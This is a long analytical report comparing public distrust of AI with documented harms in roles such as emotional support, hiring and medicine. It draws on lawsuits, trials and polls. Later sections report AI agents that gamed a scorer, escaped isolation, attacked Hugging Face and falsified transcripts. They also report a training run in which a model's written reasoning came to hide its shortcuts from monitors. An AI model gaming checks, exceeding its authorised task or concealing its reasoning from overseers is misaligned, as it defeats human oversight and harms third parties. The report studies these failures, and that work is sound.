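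By October 2025, OpenAI said its latest models were over 95 percent reliable in a set of difficult long conversations. The company chose the conversations and defined what counted as a good answer, so outsiders can't easily judge how much safer users are.

### What the lawsuits allege

The first prominent case concerned Character.AI, an app where users talk to invented characters. Megan Garcia sued the company and Google in 2024 over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. Harrison Dupré reports in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026) that the case ended in a settlement and led to a wave of other lawsuits. The accounts of the most recent suits come from the plaintiffs' lawyers at Tech Justice Law (2026) and from Common Dreams' *'Should Terrify All of Us'* (2026).

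| Suit | Allegation | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Garcia against Character.AI and Google, 2024 | A boy of 14 died by suicide because of intimate conversations with chatbots | Settled |
| Raine against OpenAI, 2025 | ChatGPT drew a boy of 16 away from his family and helped him plan his suicide | OpenAI denies responsibility |
| Habib against OpenAI, October 2026 | Three months of philosophical conversations led a boy of 15 to suicide | Expected to join other California cases |
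| Hill and Works against OpenAI, October 2026 | Months of manipulation caused psychosis in two users, who are recovering | Expected to join other California cases |
| Suit against Google, November 2026 | Gemini helped a girl of 13 plan how to kill herself | Newly filed |

None of these suits appears to have produced a verdict on whether a chatbot caused a death. In the Garcia case, a judge allowed most of the claims to proceed in 2025, which meant only that they could succeed if the facts were as alleged. The parties then settled before those facts were tested at trial. In the Raine case, OpenAI replied that the boy had been suicidal before he used ChatGPT, that he had got around its safeguards, and that the chatbot had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. If that count is right, the safeguard triggered repeatedly but did not protect him.

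A California court has combined a number of the ChatGPT cases into one proceeding, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), in which the company asks people to reserve judgment until the facts emerge. The cases raise different questions about cause. Mathias Habib had no history of mental illness, according to his family's lawyers. The plaintiff in another 2026 suit, described in Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*, already had bipolar disorder, so the dispute is over whether ChatGPT made his delusions worse.

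Character.AI stopped letting under-18s have open-ended chats with its characters in late 2025, and filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. The company blamed high development costs, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*, though its public statement also mentioned legal and regulatory difficulties. Two days after the filing, a coalition of state attorneys general told the court that any sale must address child safety and the privacy of users' chats, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). Bankruptcy is not a finding of fault, and it normally pauses lawsuits against a company, so families with open claims may wait longer for their cases to be resolved.

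A death after long conversations with a chatbot is, by itself, weak evidence that the chatbot caused it. Roughly 9 people in 100,000 die by suicide worldwide each year. At that rate, about 80,000 of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users would die by suicide in a year even if the chatbot had no effect on anyone. The case against the companies therefore depends on what the chatbots wrote. The plaintiffs' general account of how the chatbots failed matches what OpenAI has admitted about sycophancy and long conversations, but a court would still have to decide whether that failure caused a particular death.

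### Over a million people a week

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a given week, 0.15 percent of users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Another 0.07 percent show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15 percent show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, with some overlap between the groups. The first figure would be 1.35 million of the 900 million weekly users that OpenAI reported four months later.

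The estimate counts people who show signs of suicidal planning, whatever the cause. Many were presumably already suicidal and turned to ChatGPT out of desperation, as the high use among severely distressed people suggests. To find out whether ChatGPT makes people suicidal, researchers would need to compare its users over time with equally distressed people who don't use it. The estimate also doesn't cover how ChatGPT replied or whether the users then got help.

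It is also unclear whether 0.15 percent is high. In American government surveys, about 1.4 percent of adults say they made a suicide plan in the past year. If a period of suicide planning typically lasts five or six weeks, around 0.15 percent of adults would be in one at any given time, and far fewer if it lasts a few days.

The detection is also imperfect, and OpenAI warns that it has to accept some false alarms to avoid missing too many real cases. When real cases are rare, many of the flags can be wrong, as with software that looks for AI-written essays. False alarms would make the estimate too high, and missed cases would make it too low.

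### Trials of chatbots as therapy and company

The best evidence that a chatbot can help comes from Therabot, which researchers at Dartmouth College built for therapy and trained on conversations written with experts. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz et al., 2025) randomly assigned 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or an eating disorder to four weeks with Therabot or to a waiting list. Among those with depression, scores on a 27-point symptom scale fell by 6.1 points with Therabot and 2.6 points without it. Anxiety and eating-disorder symptoms also improved more in the Therabot group.

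People on a waiting list get no attention and know that they are missing out, so it is easy for a treatment to do better by comparison. Unlike with ordinary chatbots, staff in the trial read the conversations, stepped in 15 times over concerns about a participant's safety and corrected inappropriate answers from Therabot 13 times. Only 106 people used Therabot, so even if none of them had come to serious harm, the true rate of serious harm could have been nearly 3 percent. The results support supervised AI therapy but provide little evidence about unsupervised use of ChatGPT.

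Studies of loneliness have had mixed results. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas et al., 2024) found that talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching videos did. Its longest experiment lasted a week. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang et al., 2025), by a team from MIT and OpenAI, followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks. The heaviest users ended up lonelier, more dependent on the chatbot and less sociable with other people.

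The second study randomly assigned participants to text or voice and to different kinds of conversation, but they chose how long to talk, so this result doesn't come from the randomised part. Lonely people may have talked more. The study also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether ChatGPT made the average user more or less lonely.

Users report more benefit than harm. Of the British adults who had used AI for mental health support, 68 percent told King's College London that it had been good for their mental health and 12 percent that it had been bad. Verasight's *For many users, AI chatbots don't affect loneliness* (2026), a poll of 496 Americans, found that 10 percent felt less lonely because of chatbots, 5 percent felt lonelier and 45 percent noticed no change. But people can misjudge such effects, users who have become delusional may not realize it, and polls can't include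 anyone who has died.

### Rare harm among many users

People object least to AI in emotional support, yet the most serious harm they have attributed to it in any of these roles is a death linked to that use. This counts against the idea that distrust tracks failure, but less strongly because most users would never encounter such harm. If, for illustration, ChatGPT made things worse for one in every thousand of the 1.35 million people a week who show signs of suicidal planning, it would harm 1,350 people a week. That is a terrible number, but it is fewer than one in 600,000 of all weekly users, so someone judging by the typical user's experience would see nothing wrong.

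The benefits are harder to count than the harms because people don't file lawsuits when a chatbot talks them out of suicide. Emotional support from AI may therefore prevent more deaths than it causes, and the public may be right to tolerate it, but the reverse is also possible. Either way, an average hides the difference between an adult upset about a divorce and a teenager planning suicide, and "personal crises" in Eriksson's question could describe either.

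## How closely do distrust and failures match across roles?

Most surveys of distrust don't record what people expect AI to get wrong, so they can't test whether those expectations match the ways AI fails. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing this in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*. They asked 960 Americans about an imaginary chatbot in 24 everyday situations, such as planning a meal or contesting a parking ticket. The situations covered 12 failure modes, and many came from real incidents. About half the participants read only what somebody was using the chatbot for and wrote down what might go wrong. The rest also read what went wrong and judged how likely it was.

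### What people expect a chatbot to get wrong

Of the answers about what might go wrong, 27.8 percent mentioned poor output, such as robotic or long-winded text, and 26.7 percent mentioned invented facts. Participants rarely mentioned malicious use or how developers collect and use data, though both are common in incident reports. In Rao's comparison, AI developers also overlooked malicious use.

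People were better at recognising misuse than at thinking of it. When participants read about specific failures, they generally thought those caused by how people use AI were likelier than those caused by the model. Everyone who read about students handing in AI-written essays called it very likely. Failures of use are also the most common type in incident reports. Participants thought physical harm was less likely than other harms, and it is the rarest harm in those reports. Li and colleagues suggest that people may have learned about misuse from the news. Most incident reports also come from the news, which weakens this agreement as evidence.

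The setting largely determined which harms people imagined. In two of the situations, the chatbot failed in the same way, by lacking common sense. When it forgot Kenya in a trivia quiz, participants expected false beliefs and a loss of trust. When it put cereal containing nuts in a recipe for a guest with an allergy, they expected injury. Participants named much the same harms whether or not they had read how the chatbot failed. People asked about a robot that changes diapers may likewise picture an injured baby, whatever the robot's actual weaknesses.

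The sample was unusual because 93 percent of participants already used generative AI. Of all participants, 85 percent had used ChatGPT, compared with 34 percent of Americans in a Pew survey. The few non-users were more likely to mention data collection as a problem, so the general public may be more aware of it than these results suggest.

Most situations also asked participants to imagine themselves as the user, and few people imagine themselves using AI to commit a crime. When Pew asked more broadly about risks to society, 11 percent of those who rated the risks as high named misuse, according to an interview on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation. Several of the study's situations took place in classrooms, but none involved childcare, a job application or a person in crisis. The study is therefore weak evidence about most of the roles compared here.

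### Do experts make a fair yardstick?

If incident records are a poor standard for judging public distrust, expert opinion might be a better one. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *Misalignments in AI Perception*, asked about 1,100 members of the German public and 119 academic AI experts to rate statements about what AI will do within ten years. Each person rated 15 of 71 statements, drawn at random. On a scale from −100 (low risk) to 100 (high risk), the public's ratings averaged 35 and the experts' 19. These are the ratings for statements close to the roles discussed so far:

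| In ten years, AI... | Risk according to experts | Risk according to the public |
|---|---|---|
| Decides on hiring, promotions and dismissals | 56 | 58 |
| Decides on medical treatments | 13 | 46 |
| Teaches students | 4 | 27 |
| Carries out medical diagnoses | 5 | 21 |
| Advises me in uncertain times | 17 | 20 |
| Talks with older people in care | −23 | −6 |

Both groups considered hiring the riskiest of the six and conversation in eldercare the least risky. They disagreed most about treatment decisions. But only about 25 experts rated each statement, so differences of 10 or 20 points between the experts' scores could easily be due to chance.

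In American surveys, experts and the public also rank AI's uses in a similar order, but experts are more optimistic. Stanford HAI reports that in Pew surveys from 2024, 84 percent of experts but only 44 percent of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on medical care over the next 20 years. The figures were 73 and 23 percent for how people do their jobs, and 61 and 24 percent for school education. Both groups were most hopeful about medical care and least hopeful about news, elections and personal relationships.

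Experts know more about how AI works, but the gap between their views and the public's is not a reliable measure of public error. The experts in Pew's survey had written papers for or presented at AI conferences, and said their work related to AI. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Pew's Eileen Yam and her interviewer discussed the possibility that people who expected AI to harm them had avoided the field or left it. In the survey, 76 percent of experts expected AI to benefit them personally, compared with 24 percent of the public. Both groups could be right, because hiring software can benefit the person who builds it and harm an applicant it rejects.

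Experts can also misjudge how other people live with AI. According to EMARKETER's *Experts miscalculate consumers' AI trust and use*, 79 percent of experts thought that people use AI several times a day, but only 27 percent of people said they do. Some of that gap may be the public's mistake, since people don't always notice the AI in a map or a search engine. Someone can also know how a language model works without knowing how a tired nurse will respond to its alerts. Neither group's predictions about the next 20 years can be checked yet.

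Experts see some dangers as greater than the public does, however. In Brauner's study, they rated the risk of AI favouring certain groups at 62, and the public rated it at 38. *Comparing general public views with expert opinions*, which reports an older pair of surveys from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future centre, found that 70 percent of technology experts expected AI to do more harm than good to wealth equality, compared with 37 percent of the public. Experts were also more worried than the public about privacy and elections, though less worried about jobs.

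When experts share a public worry about AI, their view should count for more than when they offer reassurance, because their interests mostly push them towards optimism. So Brauner's results support public distrust of AI in hiring decisions. They don't show that the public is wrong about treatment decisions, because the experts may have rated what AI can do in a good hospital, while patients may think of the hospital they use.

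### Fear of AI that works too well

Fear of losing a job to AI is easier to test than most worries because researchers can compare it with employment records. It differs from the distrust discussed so far because a worker who expects AI to replace her usually expects it to succeed at her job, or at least satisfy her employer.

*The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* (2026), by Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues, surveyed about 25,000 American workers between December 2024 and March 2026. On average, workers put their chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years at 20 percent. The average was 25 percent among those who used AI at work and 18 percent among the rest. If 20 percent of workers did lose their jobs to AI over two years, about 11 percent would lose them each year (1 − √0.8). About 16 percent of workers now lose a job each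 year for any reason.

The researchers looked for job losses by comparing occupations where language models could do many tasks with those where they could do few, before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. If AI were destroying jobs, the first group should have fared worse after the release. In occupations where predicted use of AI was ten percentage points higher, job postings fell 2.7 percent more, and the share of workers becoming unemployed each month rose 0.14 percentage points more. Neither difference was statistically significant, and the margin of error rules out a relative fall in postings of more than about 8 percent.

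These results don't show that the workers are wrong, mainly because the data end before the period the workers were predicting. The data on postings end in February 2025 and the data on layoffs in November 2025. Workers who didn't use AI on the job first answered the question in March 2026, when they predicted what would happen by March 2028. Hartley and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the workers are correctly predicting future losses.

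Some evidence also suggests that losses have already begun. When the researchers measured exposure with a score from the AI company Anthropic, based largely on how people actually use AI, postings fell by a statistically significant 11 percent for the same ten-point difference. They put little weight on this result because firms that were already cutting costs may have been the quickest to adopt AI. They also cite several studies, including one by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, that found falling employment among young and entry-level workers. Graduates who never get a first job aren't counted as layoffs. Because the researchers' method compares occupations, it can't detect a loss that affects all of them equally.

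So far, workers' fear is well above the measured harm, but they may be right about the direction. Their fear also has political effects. AlphaGalileo's *Perceiving AI as a 'job killer' negatively influences attitudes toward democracy* describes a study in which researchers in Munich and Vienna found that people who believe AI is replacing human labour become less satisfied with democracy and participate less in debates about technology.

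Workers who used AI more were more afraid of losing their jobs, even compared with people of similar backgrounds in the same broad type of occupation. An extra ten hours of use a week was associated with a 3.2-point higher estimate of the chance of job loss. In Eriksson's survey, by contrast, people with more experience of AI were more accepting of it. These findings are compatible, because someone who watches AI write good code may stop doubting that it can do the work and start worrying that they will no longer be paid to do it. A better safety record would calm people who fear that AI will fail, but it could make the worry about jobs worse.

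### An illustrative ranking of six roles

The comparison below ranks the six roles by distrust and by documented harm. It is an illustration, because nobody has measured harm in all six roles on the same scale. The distrust ranking comes from Eriksson's acceptability scores, using medical advice to represent medicine, unreviewed grading to represent teaching, and support in a crisis to represent emotional support.

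One way to rank harm is to count incidents. The incident databases don't sort cases by role, so the closest substitute is the number of legal claims described above, though many are unproven. Hiring, for example, has three: the Workday and Eightfold lawsuits and the iTutorGroup settlement.

A second rule scores each role on how severe the harm was and how strong the evidence is. Severity is 3 for a death, 2 for losing care or work or for an unwarranted investigation of a family, and 1 for lost learning. Evidence is 3 if a court case or a controlled or statistical study has established the harm, 2 if audits support it but its real effect is in dispute, and 1 if it is only alleged. The total is the product of the two scores. Emotional support gets 3 for severity but 1 for evidence, because no court has decided whether a chatbot caused a death. Eldercare gets 2 for severity and 3 for evidence,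 because the Arkansas lawsuit revealed the coding error that cut people's hours. Roles with equal totals share the average of their ranks.

| Role | Distrust rank | Legal claims | Rank by claims | Severity × evidence | Rank by severity and evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Childcare | 1 | 0 | 5.5 | 2 × 2 = 4 | 3.5 |
| Hiring | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 × 2 = 4 | 3.5 |
| Eldercare | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 × 3 = 6 | 1.5 |
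| Medicine | 4 | 2 | 3 | 2 × 3 = 6 | 1.5 |
| Teaching | 5 | 0 | 5.5 | 1 × 3 = 3 | 5.5 |
| Emotional support | 6 | 6 | 1 | 3 × 1 = 3 | 5.5 |

Spearman's coefficient measures how closely two rankings agree. It is 1 if they are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. The formula is

coefficient = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a role's two ranks, Σd² is the sum of the squared differences, and n is the number of roles. With six roles, n(n² − 1) is 6 × 35 = 210.

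For legal claims, the squared differences in table order are 20.25, 0, 1, 1, 0.25 and 25. They add up to 47.5, so the coefficient is 1 − 285/210 = −0.36. People would seem to distrust AI slightly more in roles where it does less harm.

For severity and evidence, the squared differences are 6.25, 2.25, 2.25, 6.25, 0.25 and 0.25. They add up to 17.5, and the coefficient is 1 − 105/210 = 0.50. Now distrust seems to follow harm moderately well. (The formula is slightly inexact when roles share ranks, but the exact values, −0.38 and 0.48, are nearly the same.)

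With only six roles, a coefficient must be at least 0.886 to be statistically significant at the 5 percent level. That requires Σd² to be 4 or less, so the two rankings must be almost identical. Both results are well below that threshold, and neither is good evidence for or against a match between the rankings.

Small changes in judgement also change the coefficient a lot. OpenAI has admitted to some of the failures that plaintiffs describe, so one could reasonably raise the evidence score for emotional support from 1 to 2. That role's total would then be 6, the same as medicine and eldercare, and the coefficient would fall from 0.50 to −0.16. The result for legal claims depends just as heavily on emotional support. The coefficient for the other five roles alone is 0.13.

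The count of claims also does not account for how often people use AI in each role, which nobody has measured in comparable units. Even that measurement would not fix the childcare row, which compares people's distrust of a robot with harm from software that flags families for investigation.

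## Do public worries reach the failures that alignment researchers study?

Pollsters usually ask about AI in a particular role, but some failures come from the model itself and can occur in any role. Alignment failures are cases where an AI system pursues something other than what its developers or users intended. A chatbot that misreads a symptom has made an ordinary mistake at its intended task, whereas a misaligned chatbot may be competently doing a different task.

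### Failures that belong to the model

Developers can't directly reward a model for good work, so they reward something they can score, such as whether a program passes its tests. The model may then learn to raise the score without doing the work, for instance by rewriting the tests. Researchers call this specification gaming or reward hacking. Sycophancy can arise in the same way when users' approval counts towards the score.

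A model may also deceive its overseers by hiding what it did or by behaving well only when somebody seems to be checking. It may also go beyond what anyone authorised. For example, an agent (an AI system that carries out tasks by itself) asked to tidy one person's calendar might cancel other people's meetings to do it. The alignment chapter of Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers gaming, cheating and overreach together.

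The same model can fill many roles. GPT-4o was the model behind a talking teddy bear, the default for people who confided in ChatGPT, and the tool Rao's team used to sort incidents. A flaw in its behavior that came from training could have appeared in all three. Comparing roles can't directly reveal a flaw they share, so we can learn little about alignment from the rankings of distrust and harm above.

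### Agents that attacked another company

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could break into practice software. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, which evaluates AI systems, and another research group, Redwood Research.

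Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of a mistake in the test, so they looked for another way to get a passing score. They soon found one, but they expected the automated scorer to check how they had got their answers, which OpenAI had apparently never set it up to do. They tried to get around this check, and according to their written reasoning, they carried out the attack mainly to learn how the scorer worked rather than to steal the answers.

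The incident combined gaming with overreach, since agents joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their assigned task. Deception is less clear-cut. About 7 percent of the transcripts that METR evaluated contained entries that agents had falsified, all in small trials. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes that agents rarely seemed to want to deceive people and were mostly trying to fool the scorer. But investigators also rely on transcripts, so a successful method of falsifying them could have misled people too.

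These counts are approximate. The investigators used AI agents for much of the reading because there was so much material, and they describe the agents as often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report.

According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model mainly responsible was an internal research prototype that the company did not intend to release. But The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* mentions similar incidents at Anthropic and dozens more that METR has documented across all the major AI companies.

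### A penalty that made shortcuts harder to see

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and overseers can read it for signs of cheating. This works only if the reasoning mentions the cheating. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to a model's written reasoning.

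*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes results from Google's safety report. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 percent at the start of training to 36.4 percent by the end. Signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves became 26 percent more frequent, but an overseer who only counted words associated with shortcuts would have thought the problem was shrinking, because those words became 61 percent less frequent.

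If shortcuts increased in proportion to those signs, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The number taken silently would have risen from about 11 to 46 (126 × 0.364), roughly fourfold.

In a comparable run where the penalty no longer affected the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often throughout, which suggests that the penalty caused the change. The affected run was small and not part of any production model, so its percentages can't be assumed to apply to Google's products. Training penalized certain words and the model used them less, which doesn't show that it set out to deceive anyone.

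### What a patient or job applicant could notice

If a hospital scored its scheduling software on the share of urgent patients who see a doctor within an hour, the software could improve its score by classifying fewer patients as urgent. A patient who waited three hours would probably blame a crowded hospital. Similarly, if an employer scored a screening agent on how often recruiters accepted its shortlist, the agent might learn to pick people who resemble earlier hires. A rejected applicant would see only the usual email. In both cases, the system's written explanation might leave out the shortcut, as in Google's training run, and then the staff wouldn't know about it either.

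The hospital could find the problem by comparing thousands of classifications with what later happened to the patients. A patient sees only their own case, and nearly half of Americans don't know whether AI has played any part in their care. Even developers can miss failures in their own systems. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was not aware of its agents' attack on Hugging Face.

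This makes it hard to interpret the share of recorded harms, under 1 percent, that Rao's team attributed to AI pursuing its own goals. Such harms may be rare, or victims and journalists may mistake them for delays, errors or bad luck. Either way, few people can have learned to fear alignment failures from personal experience.

### Polls on pace and control

Even so, many people worry about losing control of AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll of 2,140 American adults by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. In late September 2026, 64 percent said AI was developing too fast and 8 percent said too slowly. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

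The question about control is closer to alignment than the question about pace. Democrats were much more likely than Republicans to call the pace too fast (76 percent to 54 percent), but similar shares of both wanted AI kept under human control. People can also object to the pace for reasons unrelated to alignment. A truck driver interviewed for *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) named job losses as his main concern, though he also mentioned *The Terminator*. Job replacement was also the main fear in an August survey, according to TechRadar's *Over half of Americans are concerned about AI in daily life*.

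It is unclear whether the July incident changed opinion. Before it, around 60 percent of people in various polls were concerned about losing control of AI, according to Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, who saw no strong evidence that fear of the gravest risks was growing. Polls from September 2026 give higher figures:

- In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73 percent of Americans were concerned about a potential threat to human survival.
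- In Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), about two-thirds saw at least a moderate risk that it could.

These questions differ from the earlier ones, and some of the earlier polls took place outside the United States, so the figures don't measure a rise. Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) is better evidence of one, but the July incident was not the only possible cause. By September, leaders of AI companies were calling for a slowdown. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) describes a Politico poll in which most Americans believed such leaders' warnings that AI could destroy humanity. Pollsters would have needed to ask the same question just before and just after the news broke to isolate the effect of the incident.

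People who fear for human survival don't necessarily want to abandon AI. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans wanted to slow AI development rather than stop it. In Quinnipiac's poll, Americans were much more worried about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humans.

### Does talk of catastrophe crowd out present harms?

Some critics argue that warnings about human extinction distract people from harms that AI is already causing. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate effects on society, or its benefits, according to Neuroscience News' *People Worry More About Today's AI Harms Than Future Catastrophes*.

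Headlines about AI catastrophe made participants more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms such as bias and misinformation. Whatever they read, participants worried much more about present harms than about catastrophe.

This is good evidence that one fear doesn't simply replace another in people's minds, but it is weaker evidence about politics. A survey respondent can rate every danger as serious, whereas legislatures have limited time and newspapers have limited space. Warnings about extinction could still draw political and media attention away from bias without making anybody care less about it.

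The July incident also fits poorly into the contrast between present harms and future catastrophes, since it had already happened and was not a catastrophe. Someone who worries only about biased hiring software and human extinction could overlook an agent that cheats at its work.

People may also not be moved to act by the same things that worry them. Trippenbach and colleagues tested campaign messages on 1,063 people and found that messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise participants, while messages about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. The researchers suggest that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to relate extinction to their own lives. They also note that web searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until stories about suicides linked to AI appeared in August 2025.

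Two of the four researchers, Trippenbach and Scala, work for the Seismic Foundation, which campaigns for public pressure to regulate AI, and the team uses the results to support that strategy. Their tests measure persuasion, and a message can fail to persuade even if the danger is real. The tests also predate the July incident, so extinction may have seemed more abstract then. But the results suggest that politicians will hear more about jobs and children than about alignment, even if most voters would say they want AI under control.

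### Objections to the unnatural

One view is that the public distrusts AI for reasons that have little to do with alignment failures. People object to machines that seem cold or unnatural, and a misaligned system may seem neither. A sycophantic chatbot, for example, is warm and pleasant, and people accepted emotional support most readily of the eight uses compared earlier.

The ratings that Eriksson and colleagues collected give this view some support. Below are several uses from their survey, along with the scores that their equations predict from the five descriptions:

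| Use of AI | Acceptability (1–7) | Predicted score | Risky | Unnatural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launching nuclear weapons | 1.31 | 1.34 | 94% | 62% |
| Sentencing criminals without human review | 1.85 | 1.83 | 91% | 50% |
| Romantic relationship with a robot | 1.89 | 1.91 | 42% | 97% |
| Surgery with no doctor present | 1.90 | 1.96 | 96% | 63% |
| Passenger flights with no pilot | 1.94 | 2.08 | 93% | 58% |
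| Air traffic control without human oversight | 2.20 | 2.69 | 85% | 38% |
| Following advice too complex for any human to understand | 3.06 | 3.10 | 77% | 27% |
| Managing electricity and water systems | 3.51 | 3.69 | 81% | 29% |

Following advice that nobody can understand is probably the closest of these to the problem alignment researchers describe, because no one can check the advice's real purpose. Yet people found it far more acceptable than a romance with a robot, which puts fewer people at risk. They objected even less to AI running electricity and water systems, though that use also scored below neutral and 81 percent called it risky.

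People seem especially comfortable with AI doing tedious office work. In the same survey, 87 percent saw a benefit in using it for tasks such as data entry and sorting emails, the highest share for any use. But an agent doing such work with access to a company's computers resembles the agents in the July incident more than a robot surgeon does.

### Objections to AI that acts alone

The opposing view is that people reject AI most firmly where it would act alone and a failure would be disastrous, and that this is sensible if nobody can verify that a model is aligned. Verifying alignment is currently hard. Google's training run shows that a model's written reasoning can become less informative, and the models in Vohra and Ravikiran's hiring audit usually recognised an obvious fairness test when asked about it.

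A simple formula shows why people could be right without knowing anything about alignment:

expected harm = chance of an unintended act × chance that nobody stops it × damage

Suppose, with invented numbers, that people would fail to stop 90 percent of unintended acts by an AI system in charge of missiles, and that each unstopped act would do 10,000 units of damage. For an email assistant, the figures are 20 percent and 1 unit. If both systems run on the same model and are equally likely to do something unintended, the missile system's expected harm is 45,000 times as great (9,000 / 0.2). That ratio is the same whether the model misbehaves once in a hundred decisions or once in a billion. People can therefore rank the roles correctly even if they know only the stakes and who is in charge.

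In practice, the chance of an unintended act may differ between roles. Many of the agents that cheated in July had impossible tasks, so unrealistic targets could make a role more dangerous than others with the same stakes.

The lowest scores in Eriksson's survey broadly fit this view. Of the 12 uses that averaged below 2, seven put AI in charge of weapons, a criminal sentence, a flight, an operation, a birth or a small child. Two involve companies that make an AI system unsafe, by training it on false data or by forcing it past its safety limits. But the other three are romantic relationships with robots, sexual relationships with robots, and merging a pet with AI, and the more obvious objection to these is that they are unnatural.

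People also accept two of the main tools for controlling a misaligned system. They gave a rating of 4.12 to a company that inspects an AI system's internal decision-making without telling it, and 5.24 to an organisation that shuts down an AI system that claims to be conscious and asks to continue. Many people would evidently let humans overrule a machine even when it objects, which is consistent with the wish for human control in the Associated Press poll.

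It is less clear that people object to autonomy itself. If they did, uses with no human in charge should score below what the five descriptions predict. Air traffic control scores half a point below its prediction, but the others in the table score close to theirs, partly because Eriksson's team fitted the equations to these same uses. Still, autonomy seems to matter mostly because it makes a use look risky, unnatural or unaccountable. Even for nuclear weapons, unnaturalness lowers the predicted score slightly more than risk does (1.62 points against 1.54).

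People would probably still object to autonomous AI judges even if somebody proved that a model was aligned, which suggests that their objection isn't only about alignment. In Friis and Riley's survey, administrative law judges and hearing officers had one of the highest repugnance scores. Some respondents may have doubted that anyone could prove a machine trustworthy, but others probably think that only a person should judge a person. Evidence may overcome objections to pilotless planes more easily, since a passenger mainly wants to land safely.

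Distrust of AI that acts alone gives some protection against alignment failures, even if most people have never heard of them. It limits the damage a misaligned model could do in a courtroom or an operating theatre. That distrust would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because the agents were not filling any public role. Independent safety standards for AI companies, which 86 percent of Americans supported in Quinnipiac's poll, could cover a model while its developer is still testing it.

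## Does human review prevent the failures people fear?

Most Americans now use AI, but very few want it to make important decisions alone. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports a survey of 5,154 US adults in the summer of 2026. It found that 72 percent had used at least one major AI tool, up from 50 percent in late 2024. Fewer than one in ten would let AI decide without supervision who gets a job, a loan, a college place, parole or earlier medical treatment. Depending on the decision, 45 to 54 percent wanted AI to have no part in it. Others would accept AI as an assistant, for example 34 percent for hiring and 26 percent for parole.

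Human review requires a person to check or make the final decision when AI is used. It partly addresses the worry about accountability, because a rejected applicant has someone to ask for an explanation. Whether it also prevents errors depends on the reviewer.

### What a reviewer needs

A useful reviewer has enough time, information that the AI system lacks, the skill to recognise an error, the authority to overrule the system and a reason to do so.

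*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on judges and risk algorithms, explains that a judge improves on an algorithm only if the judge's extra information outweighs the extra noise. The algorithm predicts reoffending from recorded facts such as age and past convictions. A judge also notices things that nobody recorded, such as remorse or a gang tattoo, but may be swayed by tiredness or a defendant's manner. Human discretion does sometimes improve results. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of college advisers who worked with an algorithm, gives suggestive evidence that students did better because advisers used their own discretion. A reviewer who sees only the AI's summary of a case lacks this extra information and has nothing to check the summary against.

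Having enough time for review is the condition most easily broken. If Cigna's doctors refused insurance claims at about one a second, as alleged, they could not have checked them. Reviewers' skill is harder to judge, because they seldom find out whether they were right to overrule the AI. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), a reanalysis of 74 studies, links AI explanations to better joint results when people also learned the outcomes of their decisions, and to worse results when they didn't.

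Reviewers may also have formal authority that they can't comfortably use. For example, UnitedHealth's medical directors officially decide on coverage, but the company's subsidiary aimed to keep patients' stays very close to the lengths the algorithm predicted.

Reviewers may agree with an algorithm to avoid blame. Albright, an economist, compared bail decisions with and without algorithmic recommendations. Recommendations to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent in marginal cases, perhaps because judges who follow them take less blame if the decision turns out badly. People also have less reason to check a reliable AI system closely. In an experiment cited in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), recruiters with a high-quality AI system read résumés less carefully and performed worse than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect one.

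### Choosing candidates with biased advice

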